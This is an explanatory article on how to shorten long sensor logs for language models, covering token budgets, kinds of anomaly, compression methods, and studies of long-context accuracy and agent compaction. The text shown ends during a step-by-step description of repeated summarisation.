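# Compressing long sensor logs for language models: effects on reasoning about anomalies

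## How weeks of sensor events reach a language model

In sensor monitoring, devices continuously measure a building, machine or patient and report readings such as a temperature, the position of a door or the current drawn by a motor. Operators store these reports in a log and search it for anomalies, which are events, missing events or patterns of events that depart from the system's normal behaviour. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language, could let a technician ask why a cold room warmed up overnight without writing a database query. But three weeks of events from a modest site produce several times more text than a leading model can process at once, so someone has to choose which part of the log to give the model and in what form.

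Most research on logs and LLMs concerns software. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on using LLMs to analyze the messages that programs write as they run, and it excludes studies that use only sensor telemetry. In both software and sensor logs, the most informative events are often rare and surrounded by many routine ones. But a software message usually includes some wording that helps explain the event, while a sensor log mostly repeats the same few phrases with different numbers.

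### What a log contains

A sensor event is one time-stamped record from a device, and the record is usually much bigger than the measurement in it. *LoRIS* (Pandey, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 850 sensors, most in hotels and student residences in Australia and Slovenia, and prints one record in full. In that record, a sensor in a guest room's shower reported 21.91 °C and 46% humidity on 19 May 2026. The record also holds the device's identifier, maker and model, its room and position, the radio frequency, the signal strength and the gateway (the receiver that passes messages on to the internet). It also includes a frame counter, which goes up by one every time the sensor transmits, whether or not the message arrives.

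Some devices report on a schedule and others only when something happens. In the hotel network, the common temperature and humidity sensors transmit every minute and the smart plugs every 10 to 15 minutes, while a door contact transmits when triggered. The whole network sends about 245,000 messages a day, an average of one per sensor every five minutes.

Before an LLM can use such a record, software has to turn it into text. *Knowledge Distillation for LLM-Based Human Activity Recognition in Homes* (2026) writes each event as a small block of named fields: a running number, the clock time, and a phrase giving the room, the sensor and what it registered. Cutting fields at this stage shortens the log. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a study of software test logs, keeping only timestamps and message text reduced the logs by about 80%. Doing the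 same to the hotel records would remove the frame counter, which Pandey and colleagues use to identify gaps in the data.

### Tokens, context window and context length

LLMs process text in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of one. The number of tokens in a log line depends heavily on its content. In *Lossless Prompt Compression via Dictionary-Encoding and In-Context Learning*, Rodrigues de Campos, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 2,000-line samples from 14 computer systems and counted between 13,959 and 111,221 tokens in each, or roughly 7 to 56 tokens a line. Terser writing helps only modestly. In an experiment in *Beyond Human-Readable* (2026), 200 events from a simulated online shop took 33 to 36 tokens a line in each of three formats, and the format with abbreviated codes used only 17% fewer tokens in total than the plain-language one.

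The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts in one call. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Context windows*, the model's reply counts toward the same limit, including any reasoning before the answer. Instructions also take up room. Labelling 16,316 turbine maintenance records in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) used 70 million input tokens, partly because the calls repeated the same lists of categories.

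Context length, unlike the context window, is the number of tokens actually given to the model in a call. A model with a window of one million tokens may be working at a context length of 50,000. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) treats the window only as an input limit, because its size does not establish what the model can do with material spread across it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a window of one million tokens and a price of $8 per million input tokens for that model, which was released in November 2026 and ranked first on the firm's index.

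### A worked example: 60 sensors for 21 days

Suppose a food warehouse has 60 sensors, and each logs an event every five minutes for 21 days. Each event is one line of about 20 tokens, with the date, time, place, sensor type and value.

- Events: 60 sensors × 12 an hour × 24 hours × 21 days = 362,880
- Tokens: 362,880 × 20 = 7,257,600, or about 7.3 million
- Tokens per day: 17,280 events × 20 = 345,600

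A one-million-token window therefore holds 2.9 days of the log, and somewhat less once the instructions and the reply are included. The figure of 20 tokens a line is an assumption, but the full log would exceed the window even at 7 tokens a line, the bottom of the range that Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues measured. It would come to 2.5 million tokens at that rate, and to more than 20 million at 56 tokens a line.

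The warehouse is not unusually busy. *DISCOVER* (2025) lists a public data set from a home with one resident, where motion, door and temperature sensors produced 1,716,039 readings in 220 days, or about 7,800 a day. That is nearly half the warehouse's rate. Medical devices produce far more. In *Flash-Fusion*, Patherya, Dhekne and Romero (2025) calculate that a heart monitor taking 200 measurements a second generates about 86 million tokens per patient per day, even at only five tokens per measurement.

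Splitting the log keeps each call within the limit without discarding anything. Eight calls of under three days each would cover the warehouse's three weeks, and one pass would cost about $58 in input. However, each call would contain only its own days. The home-activity method cuts its event list into fixed-size windows for the same reason, and *Knowledge Distillation for LLM-Based Human Activity Recognition in Homes* describes how a small window gives the model little context around an event, while a large one may draw it towards distant, irrelevant events.

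### Five kinds of anomaly

Suppose four of the 60 sensors monitor the warehouse's cold room: a thermometer, a door contact, and current meters on the compressor and defrost heater. The room can go wrong in at least five ways that look quite different in the log.

The simplest anomaly is a single extreme reading, such as when the thermometer has been steady near 4 °C and once records 40 °C. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (Alves, Pinho and Gouveia, 2026) classes an abrupt spike like this as a point anomaly. *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a study of faulty smart-home sensors, defines an outlier as a value outside the range expected at that moment, based on the sensor's recent readings or on related sensors nearby. The same 15 °C reading can therefore be alarming in the cold room and ordinary on the loading dock.

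Events can also come in the wrong order. If the defrost heater starts before the compressor has stopped, both log lines are routine and only their sequence is wrong. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) gives a software example, in which a log entry for sending mail comes before the mail service has started. It is unclear how common such faults are. Pham (2026), in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, analysed 520 incident reports from Amazon's cloud business and found unusual values in 68%, unusual frequencies in 67% and unexpected types of event in 21%. Order is not one of these three main dimensions, but cloud services are a poor guide to how often it goes wrong in equipment that has to follow a physical sequence. A faulty clock can also make events appear out of order, as in the few hotel records stamped 2105 when the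 year was 2025.

A missing event leaves no line in the log. If the thermometer reports at 02:00 and next at 02:30, anyone reading the log must know that there should have been five readings in between. Telling one cause from another requires checking the surrounding sensors. When someone accidentally unplugged a gateway in January 2026, Pandey and colleagues lost data from 235 sensors at once, for two months. When a hotel guest takes a sensor, that sensor stops reporting permanently while the ones around it continue. Missing events can also be hard to notice when overall traffic rises. In one of Pham's incidents, the events that recorded new login sessions disappeared from a region while the total number of requests rose sharply, because customers' software kept retrying.

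Slow drift is a gradual departure from the true value that cannot be detected from any single reading. Borhani and colleagues write the recorded value as x[k] + d(k − τ), where x[k] is the true reading at step k, τ is the step at which the fault begins and d is an error that keeps moving in one direction. If the cold-room thermometer drifts by 0.1 °C a day, it is off by 2.1 °C after three weeks, but the drift between consecutive readings is about 0.0003 °C, too small to show in a value printed to two decimal places. Over a 2.9-day window, the drift adds up to about 0.3 °C, which a door opening and closing could easily mask.

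In the remaining kind of anomaly, each reading is normal on its own but the combination is abnormal. Suppose the cold room is at 4.8 °C, within its limits, with the door shut and the compressor drawing its usual current. If the temperature has nevertheless been rising slowly for an hour under these conditions, the cooling may have failed. Alves and colleagues call a broken relationship between measurements an inter-metric anomaly, and Borhani and colleagues observe that many sensor faults take this form without causing a large deviation in any one sensor. This kind of anomaly can also occur within a single sensor over time. If a thermometer is stuck at exactly 4.00 °C for two days, each of its 576 readings is acceptable, but the real temperature could not stay that constant.

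### Ways of shortening the log

Compression here means any step that gives the model fewer tokens than the original log has. It is lossless if the original can be rebuilt exactly and lossy otherwise. The compression factor is the original number of tokens divided by the number after compression. Many papers instead report the fraction of tokens removed. Removing a fraction r corresponds to a factor of 1/(1 − r), so removing 80% of the tokens is a factor of 5.

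- Truncation keeps one stretch of the log, usually the most recent, and drops the rest.
- Lossless encoding writes the same content in fewer tokens, for example by giving each repeated phrase a short code.
- Counts and statistics replace the events with numbers about them, such as how many each sensor sent in an hour or the highest temperature of the day.
- Exact event lists copy chosen events word for word, perhaps every alarm and every door opening, and leave out all others.
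- Learned vectors turn the text into strings of numbers that stand in for it inside the model. *Beyond Position Bias* (2026) calls this soft compression, as against hard compression, whose result is still text. The vectors generally work only with the model they were trained for, and *IterCOMP* (2026) points out that this makes them hard to use where customers reach a model through a company's interface and have no access to its internals.
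- Summaries written by an LLM describe a stretch of the log in prose. When an agent, an LLM working through a task in many steps, has its own earlier history replaced by a shorter version in mid-task, the step is called compaction.

Lossless encoding sounds like the safe choice, so its limits deserve a closer look. Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues replace a repeated phrase with a code and put a dictionary of the codes in the prompt. For a phrase of S tokens that occurs f times and a code of M tokens, the exchange pays off when

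(1 + f) × M + S < f × S

The left side is the number of tokens needed to use the code f times and list it once in the dictionary. In the warehouse log, the words that identify the cold-room thermometer might take 8 tokens and occur 6,048 times, for a total of 48,384 tokens. A 4-token code would reduce that total to 24,204. Over whole logs, the researchers cut token counts by 60 to 80% on some systems and by 10 to 20% on others. Even an 80% reduction would leave the warehouse log at about 1.45 million tokens, too long for the context window.

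An LLM may fail to decode text that a program can always decode. In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, restored most logs almost perfectly. It did much worse on a supercomputer log full of near-identical machine numbers, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 1 is an exact copy. Sensor logs also have long runs of similar figures, so they may be closer to the supercomputer log than to the easier ones.

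Statistics shrink the log much further. One count per sensor per hour makes 60 × 24 × 21 = 30,240 numbers. At about 4 tokens each, they take 120,960 tokens, a 60-fold reduction. The table compares this with other ways of presenting the same three weeks, with costs calculated at the $8 input price.

| What the model receives | Tokens | Compression factor | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log, over eight calls | 7,257,600 | 1 | $58.06 |
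| Full log, losslessly encoded with an 80% saving | 1,451,520 | 5 | $11.61 |
| The last 2.9 days only | 1,000,000 | 7.3 | $8.00 |
| Hourly count, minimum, maximum and mean per sensor | 483,840 | 15 | $3.87 |
| Hourly count per sensor | 120,960 | 60 | $0.97 |

The 60-fold compression discards what the sensors measured. Every sensor in the warehouse reports on a schedule, so nearly all of those 30,240 numbers are 12, and they show only when a sensor stopped reporting.

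### What the model has to do with the log

Whether a shortened log is good enough depends on the question. Needle retrieval means finding one stated fact in a long input, such as what the cold-room thermometer recorded at 03:15 on day 9. One line of the log holds the answer, and the model only has to locate and copy it. Multi-step inference means combining several facts to reach an answer that no single passage states, such as whether the cold room warmed up on day 9 because its door stood open or because its compressor had stopped. The model has to find when the temperature began to rise, check whether the door was open and the compressor was running at that time, and work out which change came first. Verma tests locating a passage, adding up evidence from many passages and following a chain of dependent changes as separate abilities, because success at one does not guarantee success at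 the others.

Two things can then go wrong. In harm from length, the decisive events are in the prompt, but the model uses them less well because the prompt contains so much else. According to Anthropic's guide, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. Harm from lost information occurs when the decisive events never reach the model. Patherya and colleagues give the example of a brief spell of slow heartbeat, which no later question can recover if the summary left it out. Reducing one harm tends to increase the other. For example, hourly counts shrink the warehouse log to an eighth of the window but make both cold-room questions unanswerable.

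There are three views on how to handle this conflict. The first is to compress the log, on the grounds that a model works better with a short, relevant input than with a long one. The second is to keep the full record, in a long context or over several calls, because nobody can know in advance which details will matter. The third is to leave the log outside the prompt, in a database or file, and have the model query it. A query for all the cold-room events of day 9 would return 1,152 lines, or about 23,000 tokens, with every reading intact. But the model has to query that room and day in the first place, and it will miss an anomaly that its queries don't cover, just as it would miss one that a summary left out.

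## The case for compressing: accuracy falls as input grows

The case for compressing a log depends on whether length itself lowers accuracy, and by how much. A fair test keeps the question and the evidence the same and varies only the amount of text around them. Comparing scores on short and long documents isn't enough, because long documents often come with harder questions.

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues moved the relevant passage within a long input and found that models used it best when it was near the beginning or the end. In *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg padded the same reasoning problems to different lengths and found that accuracy fell well before the inputs reached the models' maximum length.

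### The same question in more text

In July 2025, Hong, Troynikov and Huber ran a broader set of tests for *Context Rot* on 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. All three are affiliated with Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, which is more useful to customers if models read long inputs badly. But they published their code and test material, so anyone can rerun the experiments.

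Hong and colleagues started from the usual needle-retrieval test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that shares many of the needle's words. Leading models already had near-perfect scores on this test. The researchers made it harder in several controlled ways and tested each combination of needle and haystack at 8 input lengths and 11 needle positions. Accuracy fell as the input grew in every experiment. *Context Rot* charts the scores but gives no overall figure for the decline.

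One experiment used eight needles for each question, some matching it more closely than others. The match was measured by cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is higher when their meanings are closer. The scores ranged from 0.445 to 0.829. In short inputs, the better models found even the loosely matched needles, so those were not too difficult in themselves. As the haystack grew, accuracy fell faster on them than on the close matches. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in *Lost in the Middle*.

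Questions about sensor logs tend to share few words with the lines that answer them. For example, "Why did the cold room warm up?" has no words in common with a line recording that a compressor's current fell to 0.1 A.

Another experiment added distractors, which resemble the relevant evidence but do not answer the question. Models had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the correct answer was a tip to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice instead, and another gave a classmate's advice from high school. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. The Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Confident wrong answers are harder to catch in monitoring, because a report of the wrong door opening looks just like a report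 of the right one.

A sensor log has far more than four distractors. If a technician asks about the cold-room door on day 9, the distractors include entries for the same door on 20 other days and for every other door in the building.

The haystack's content also affected accuracy, but less predictably. In a haystack of essays by the investor Paul Graham, models found needles on an unrelated subject more easily than needles that blended in. In a haystack of research papers, blending in made almost no difference. Two subjects are too few for a general conclusion. More surprisingly, all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences than when they kept them in their original order. Hong and colleagues have no firm explanation. Shuffling a sensor log would still be a bad idea, because the order of events is part of the evidence.

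In the experiment most like reading a sensor log, models had to copy a string of 25 to 10,000 words that repeated one word, such as "apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in it. A thermometer's log similarly has thousands of near-identical lines and perhaps one that differs. As the strings grew, copies became less accurate and some models began to produce words that were not in the input. Models placed the odd word more reliably when it came early. However, the output grew along with the input, so this test can't distinguish errors in reading the input from errors in writing the output.

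The most realistic comparison used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. Hong and colleagues kept 306 questions, with histories averaging about 113,000 tokens. Each model answered once from the full history and once from a focused prompt of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. Every model did significantly better with the focused prompt. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised both scores, but the focused prompt's score was still higher.

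The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. Questions about a log often also require working out the interval between two entries that are far apart.

### Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

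Finding the right entries is only part of a diagnosis. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested how irrelevant text affects problems that require no searching. It cites work by Du and colleagues in which longer input lowered scores even when retrieval was perfect. In the *Reasoning Shift* test, five models attempted 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, first with no added text and then after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, which the prompt marked as old data.

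| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Reduction in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 | 14% |
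| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 | 21% |

All five models reasoned less and scored lower, but shorter reasoning isn't always harmful. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest reduction in the study, 74%, when it answered graduate-level science questions after one unrelated problem in the same chat, yet its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. On the same questions after text by Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b reasoned 66% less and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. The researchers also tested two models on programming problems, where they lost only one or two points. In mathematics, the losses were mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty, which suggests that the models had been checking more than necessary on easy ones.

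Most of the reasoning that disappeared was checking. On an easier set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner with Shakespeare in the prompt, but its reasoning after that point shrank by 36%. The researchers then removed the last 64 tokens from reasoning that was almost finished and had the model generate 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning there in 21% of cases with only the problem in the prompt, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare added. With the added text, it also used "wait" and "alternatively" less than half as often.

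The irrelevant text also raised the model's stated confidence. Rodionov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rate partial solutions it had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt. It gave its highest rating to 41% of the solutions when the plays were removed, and to 85% when 16,000 tokens of the plays were present.

None of these experiments used sensor data, but the same effect in a monitoring system would make a model less likely to check its first explanation against the rest of the log. Suppose the cold room warms up on day 9 and the log shows that its door opened at about the same time. A model that stops at this reasonable first explanation will miss that the temperature began to rise 20 minutes before the door opened, or that the compressor had already stopped. Different faults often look alike until the log is checked again. The technician would have little warning that the model had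 skipped this check, since the model might also express more confidence in its answer.

Telling models to be more careful helps only partly. When the researchers told three of the models to reason with maximum effort, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B regained some of the accuracy they had lost when the problems followed Shakespeare's plays, but gpt-oss-120b fell further, to 61.8%. Removing the plays worked better. In one test, the researchers took reasoning that Gemma had written with the plays in the prompt and added "Wait, let's check everything again." Gemma's score rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt, and to 71.8% without them, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen gained less, rising from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them. Gemma's result is good evidence for compression because the two conditions differed only in whether the prompt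 contained the irrelevant text.

Scores hardly changed when the surplus text was olympiad theorems and their proofs instead of Shakespeare, so surplus text may be no safer when it is on topic. Even a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on the easier problems. A compressed log of 120,000 tokens would still contain many lines unrelated to the fault, so moderate compression might not prevent this effect.

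### From 8,000 to one million tokens

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight input lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to one million. One of these lengths, 64,000 tokens, covers less than five hours of the warehouse log. The tasks at these lengths test seven abilities, including retrieval, adding up scattered facts, following links through a network, and understanding code.

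For each ability, ATLAS averages a model's score over a range of lengths. If sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ, the average over lengths ℓ₀ to ℓₙ is

Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

The million-token score weights each interval between two tested lengths by its width, so the interval from 512,000 to one million tokens makes up about half of it. When Huang and colleagues extended the range from 128,000 tokens to one million, models' overall scores fell by 24.3% on average. The falls ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7. These percentages tend to understate the effect, because one of the three parts of the overall score comes from tests that have the same inputs in both ranges.

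Beyond 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash declined gradually, losing 5 to 15 points by one million tokens. Other models dropped abruptly. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points and GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 7.0. Some of these abrupt drops occurred because the test software cut out the middle of inputs that were longer than a model's context window, so they were caused by missing text rather than by length itself.

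Retrieval and question answering declined most, while code understanding held up well in most models. GPT-5.2's retrieval score dropped from 88.2 over the shorter range to 47.3 over the longer one, but its score for learning from examples in the prompt was still 98.0. A single long-context score is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for reading logs. Models that reason before answering generally declined less than other models, though Huang and colleagues point out that the two groups also differ in their training.

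ATLAS is weaker evidence than *Context Rot* that length itself lowers accuracy, because some of its tasks become harder as they grow. In the network task, for example, a longer input means a larger network to search. In this respect ATLAS is closer to a real log, where a third week of data adds events and possible explanations as well as tokens.

### How much of the decline remains

The models in *Context Rot* are now well over a year old, and newer ones are much better at retrieval. A common test is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), which Mai and Attia describe in *HELM Long Context*. The model reads a long artificial chat in which the user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs, and then has to reproduce one particular response, such as the second poem. This is closer to a sensor log than the original needle test is, because a question about the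 third door opening of the night also requires the model to pick one of several similar items by its position.

Models have improved quickly. Towards AI's *TAI #183* reports that GPT-5.2 stayed near 100% up to 256,000 tokens, where GPT-5.1's scores had fallen sharply, although this was apparently on an easier version of the test with four similar items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model in September 2026, gives scores for the version with eight. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to one million, a drop of 17.7 points. Astra scored 100.0% and 96.3% on the same ranges, a drop of 3.7 points. In a note on the release, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, the independent developer Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a lasting difficulty with long inputs.

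Following links through long inputs has improved less. In GraphWalks, the network task that ATLAS also uses, the model starts at one point and must list the points a given number of steps away. Agentpedia reports scores for two Claude models and attributes the long-context results to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The scores are F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly listed points.

| Model | Test | Score on shorter inputs | Score on longer inputs |
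|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR, eight similar items | 91.5 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8 (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, eight similar items | 100.0 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3 (512,000–1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks | 85.9 (256,000 tokens) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks | 91.1 (256,000 tokens) | 79.4 (1 million) |

Mythos 5 lost 11.7 points between the two lengths, compared with 17.8 for Opus 4.8. Some of that loss comes from the larger network rather than from length. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 81% for Astra on a test of long-context reasoning, but one score can't show how accuracy changes with length.

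The decline has therefore shrunk, and for retrieval it has almost disappeared in at least one model. If a technician wants the cold-room temperature at 03:15 on day 9, and the log fits in the window, accuracy is no longer a strong reason to compress the log for a model like Astra. It is a stronger reason for questions that combine many events, because Claude's scores on those still fall noticeably by one million tokens.

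### Cutting the log to fit the task

If surplus text is what lowers accuracy, a compressor should remove whatever the task does not require. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2025) argue for this approach in *Task-Aware Reduction for Scalable LLM–Database Systems*. They describe the number of tokens a model can take as an "attention budget", which a system should use for the lines that matter most. They object that most existing methods for shrinking logs, such as removing duplicates or reducing messages to templates, do not depend on what the user wants to know. These methods save storage space but can leave a lot of irrelevant text in the prompt.

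A task-aware system would filter the log's lines by relevance to the task before they reach the model. It would use both the structure of the records and the meaning of the text, and keep its output within a set number of tokens. Barnes and colleagues name sensor streams as one application.

If the question is why the cold room warmed up on day 9, a task-aware filter could keep only that day's readings from the room's four sensors, the same 23,000 tokens that a database query would return. This would compress the log by a factor of 315, compared with at most 5 for lossless encoding. Adding day 8, in case the fault began earlier, would double the prompt to 46,000 tokens, still less than 5% of a million-token window.

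Deciding what is relevant is the hard part. Barnes and colleagues suggest rules that look for known signals such as error codes, classifiers trained on imperfect labels from several sources, and labels produced by an LLM. Such rules suit software logs better than sensor logs, because a program can search for the word "error", but a thermometer stuck at 4.00 °C never produces it. Their paper is a proposal without experiments. They warn that sparse telemetry needs more conservative filtering than compilation errors, which may tolerate aggressive cutting.

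### Compressing without knowing the question

The main objection to this case is that Hong and colleagues built the short, focused LongMemEval prompts from the data set's own labels, with some adjustments by hand. Someone who knew the question had therefore already found the evidence and cut 113,000 tokens to 300 without losing it. The comparison shows how well a model can do after a nearly perfect selection, but not that a real compressor would select the same passages without those labels.

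*Reasoning Shift* has a similar limitation. Its padding, a Shakespeare play, is easy to separate from a mathematics problem, but nobody can say in advance which of the warehouse's 362,880 events are irrelevant.

A technician's question about the cold room on day 9 at least provides a place and a date to filter by. A nightly check of the whole warehouse for anything unusual provides neither, so the filter has to select lines before anyone knows what has gone wrong. Rules based on past faults might keep every alarm, door opening and extreme temperature but discard the run of ordinary 4.00 °C readings that would have revealed the stuck thermometer. An LLM could select the lines instead, but it would first have to read the full log, either all at once, at lengths where models become less reliable, or in pieces too short to show a slow drift.

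## The case for keeping the full record: what summaries lose

The best-controlled evidence that compression removes information needed for later reasoning comes from coding agents, which are LLMs that write and repair software over many steps. An agent's history of commands, files and test results grows much as a sensor log does, and its finished program either passes the tests or fails them, so researchers can run the same task with and without compression and compare the results. The results apply only partly to sensor logs, because an agent can often recover lost information from its files.

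Compaction is already routine in coding agents. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, from one week in June 2026. Only 7.8% of sessions triggered compaction, but these were the long ones and accounted for 44% of all tokens. A typical compaction dropped over 70% of the prompt. The researchers had no access to prompts or answers, so they couldn't tell whether the agents performed worse afterwards.

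### How, when and how much to compress

In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the work itself. Existing agents bundle three choices into one fixed policy, and the researchers varied each of them separately:

- How to compress. Truncation drops the oldest messages. Clearing replaces the text that earlier commands returned with a short placeholder, but keeps the agent's own messages and the latest outputs. Summarisation has an LLM rewrite either the whole history or only its older part. Some policies clear first and then summarise.
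- When to compress. The agent can do it after every step, or wait until the history passes a set number of tokens.
- How much to remove. The study defines depth as D = 1 − (target tokens ÷ current tokens), so a depth of 0.5 halves the history and corresponds to a compression factor of 2.

The study tested 65 policies on three open-weight models in nearly 35,000 runs. One task set was 100 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The table gives the percentage solved over three attempts at each. The models compressed their histories at thresholds between 13,000 and 21,000 tokens, and truncation and summarisation aimed to halve the history's length.

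| What the agent worked from | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 53.0% | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| History with old tool outputs cleared | 53.7% | 53.0% | 38.7% |
| Most recent part of the history | 44.3% | 55.7% | 38.3% |
| Free-form summary of the whole history | 42.0% | 52.7% | 28.3% |
| Summary of the whole history under fixed headings | 43.0% | 47.3% | 29.0% |

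Summarizing the whole history lowered Qwen's score by 11 points and GLM's by almost 13, though a free-form summary lowered Devstral's by only 3. The amount removed doesn't explain Qwen's loss, because clearing cut its total token use to 57% of the full-history figure without lowering its score, while summaries cut it to 59%. The loss depended on which material was removed. When the structured summary covered only the older part of the history and left recent messages word for word, all three models regained between 6.7 and 8.7 points.

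These tests show the harm of compression better than its benefit. Qwen could read at most 102,400 tokens in the experiment, which is about seven hours of text from the warehouse's sensors. Even its full histories were therefore shorter than most of the inputs on which *ATLAS* found large declines.

### Similar totals, different tasks

An overall score can hide much of the loss. With its full history, Qwen solved 53 of the 100 bug reports, counting a task as solved if at least two of the three attempts succeeded. Under the compression policies, it failed 6 to 14 of those 53 and solved 2 to 7 of the 47 it had missed. Under one policy, which cleared old outputs and then summarised the rest, Qwen lost eight tasks and gained seven, so its total fell only from 53 to 52.

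Some of this turnover is probably chance, because an agent may fail a task one day and solve it the next under identical conditions. Chance is a less convincing explanation for truncation, which lost 14 tasks and gained only 3.

The same problem could arise in a test of two monitors. Suppose one reads the full log and finds 53 of 100 known faults, and the other reads summaries and finds 52. The operator might choose the second because it costs less to run, without noticing that it finds none of the stuck thermometers that the first one found. A fair comparison has to list the faults that each monitor found.

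### The smallest summary that can answer

A summary fails when it erases the difference between two logs that require different answers. *KVMem* (2026) states this formally, with C(H) as the summary of a history H. If C(H₁) = C(H₂) for two different histories, nobody can tell from the summary which one occurred. Suppose that on one night the cold-room door opened ten minutes before the temperature began to rise, and on another night ten minutes after. A summary might describe both nights as "door opened once, room reached 9 °C", which hides the fact that the door could have started the warming only on the first night.

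To find how long a summary must be to avoid this, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues treat compaction as a communication problem in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Alice holds the full history and may send Bob one message. Bob then receives a question, which Alice did not know when she wrote, and must answer it from her message alone. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error below a chosen level. They prove that the smallest workable summary has exactly this length. Existing results about one-way communication therefore apply to every summariser, however capable its model.

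A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Suppose each of the warehouse's 362,880 readings contains two bits that can't be predicted from the other readings, as if it had four equally likely values. To support error-free answers about any reading, a summary then needs at least 362,880 × 2 = 725,760 bits, or about 91 kilobytes, even with perfect compression. The minimum is lower if some errors are acceptable or the questions are narrower. For example, if the technician will only ask which sensors stopped reporting for an hour or more, a short list of those sensors is enough.

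The theorem assumes that compaction happens once, before the question is known, and that the person asking does not choose the question by looking at the summary. It therefore does not cover a technician who reads the nightly summary and then asks about something in it. The theorem shows when a summary is too short to hold the necessary information, but an LLM may still be unable to write or decode one that is long enough.

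Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive a related lower bound on error, which implies that questions with detailed answers, such as those that require exact retrieval or combining several facts, allow little compression, while questions about the gist allow a lot. A method that compresses without access to the question has to divide its space among all the questions that might be asked.

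Tirmazi and colleagues also tested how close a commercial service comes to the theoretical minimum. They placed 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, in the history of Claude Opus 4.8 and ran Anthropic's compaction service on it. They told the service that every later question would be whether a particular address was on the list. The service wrote summaries of about 14,000 bits that mostly described the kinds of address on the list. Over three trials, the model then answered 51%, 54% and 56% of the questions wrongly, no better than guessing. With the whole list in the prompt, it answered 2% wrongly.

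The summaries had less than one bit for each address. Even a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, would err about a third of the time if limited to 14,000 bits. The service did much worse, although web addresses share domains and patterns that a summariser can use to save space. The full list's length, half a million tokens, did little harm to a simple lookup, but compaction made the answers useless.

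### A summary of a summary

A long-running agent compacts its history many times. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe how the rounds connect. At round t, an LLM reads the previous summary Mₜ₋₁ and the history Hₜ that has built up since, and writes a new summary Mₜ. This becomes the agent's only record of Hₜ, and also the input to the next summary. A monitor that worked the same way in the warehouse would proceed as follows:

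1. On the first night, the LLM summarises day 1, and the day's 345,600 tokens leave the prompt. (It keeps no other notes.)
2. On the second night, it reads that summary together with the log of day 2 and writes a new summary that replaces both.
3. On the twenty-first night, it reads the summary from night 20 and the log of day 21. Anything it still has from day 1 has now survived 21 rounds of summarising.

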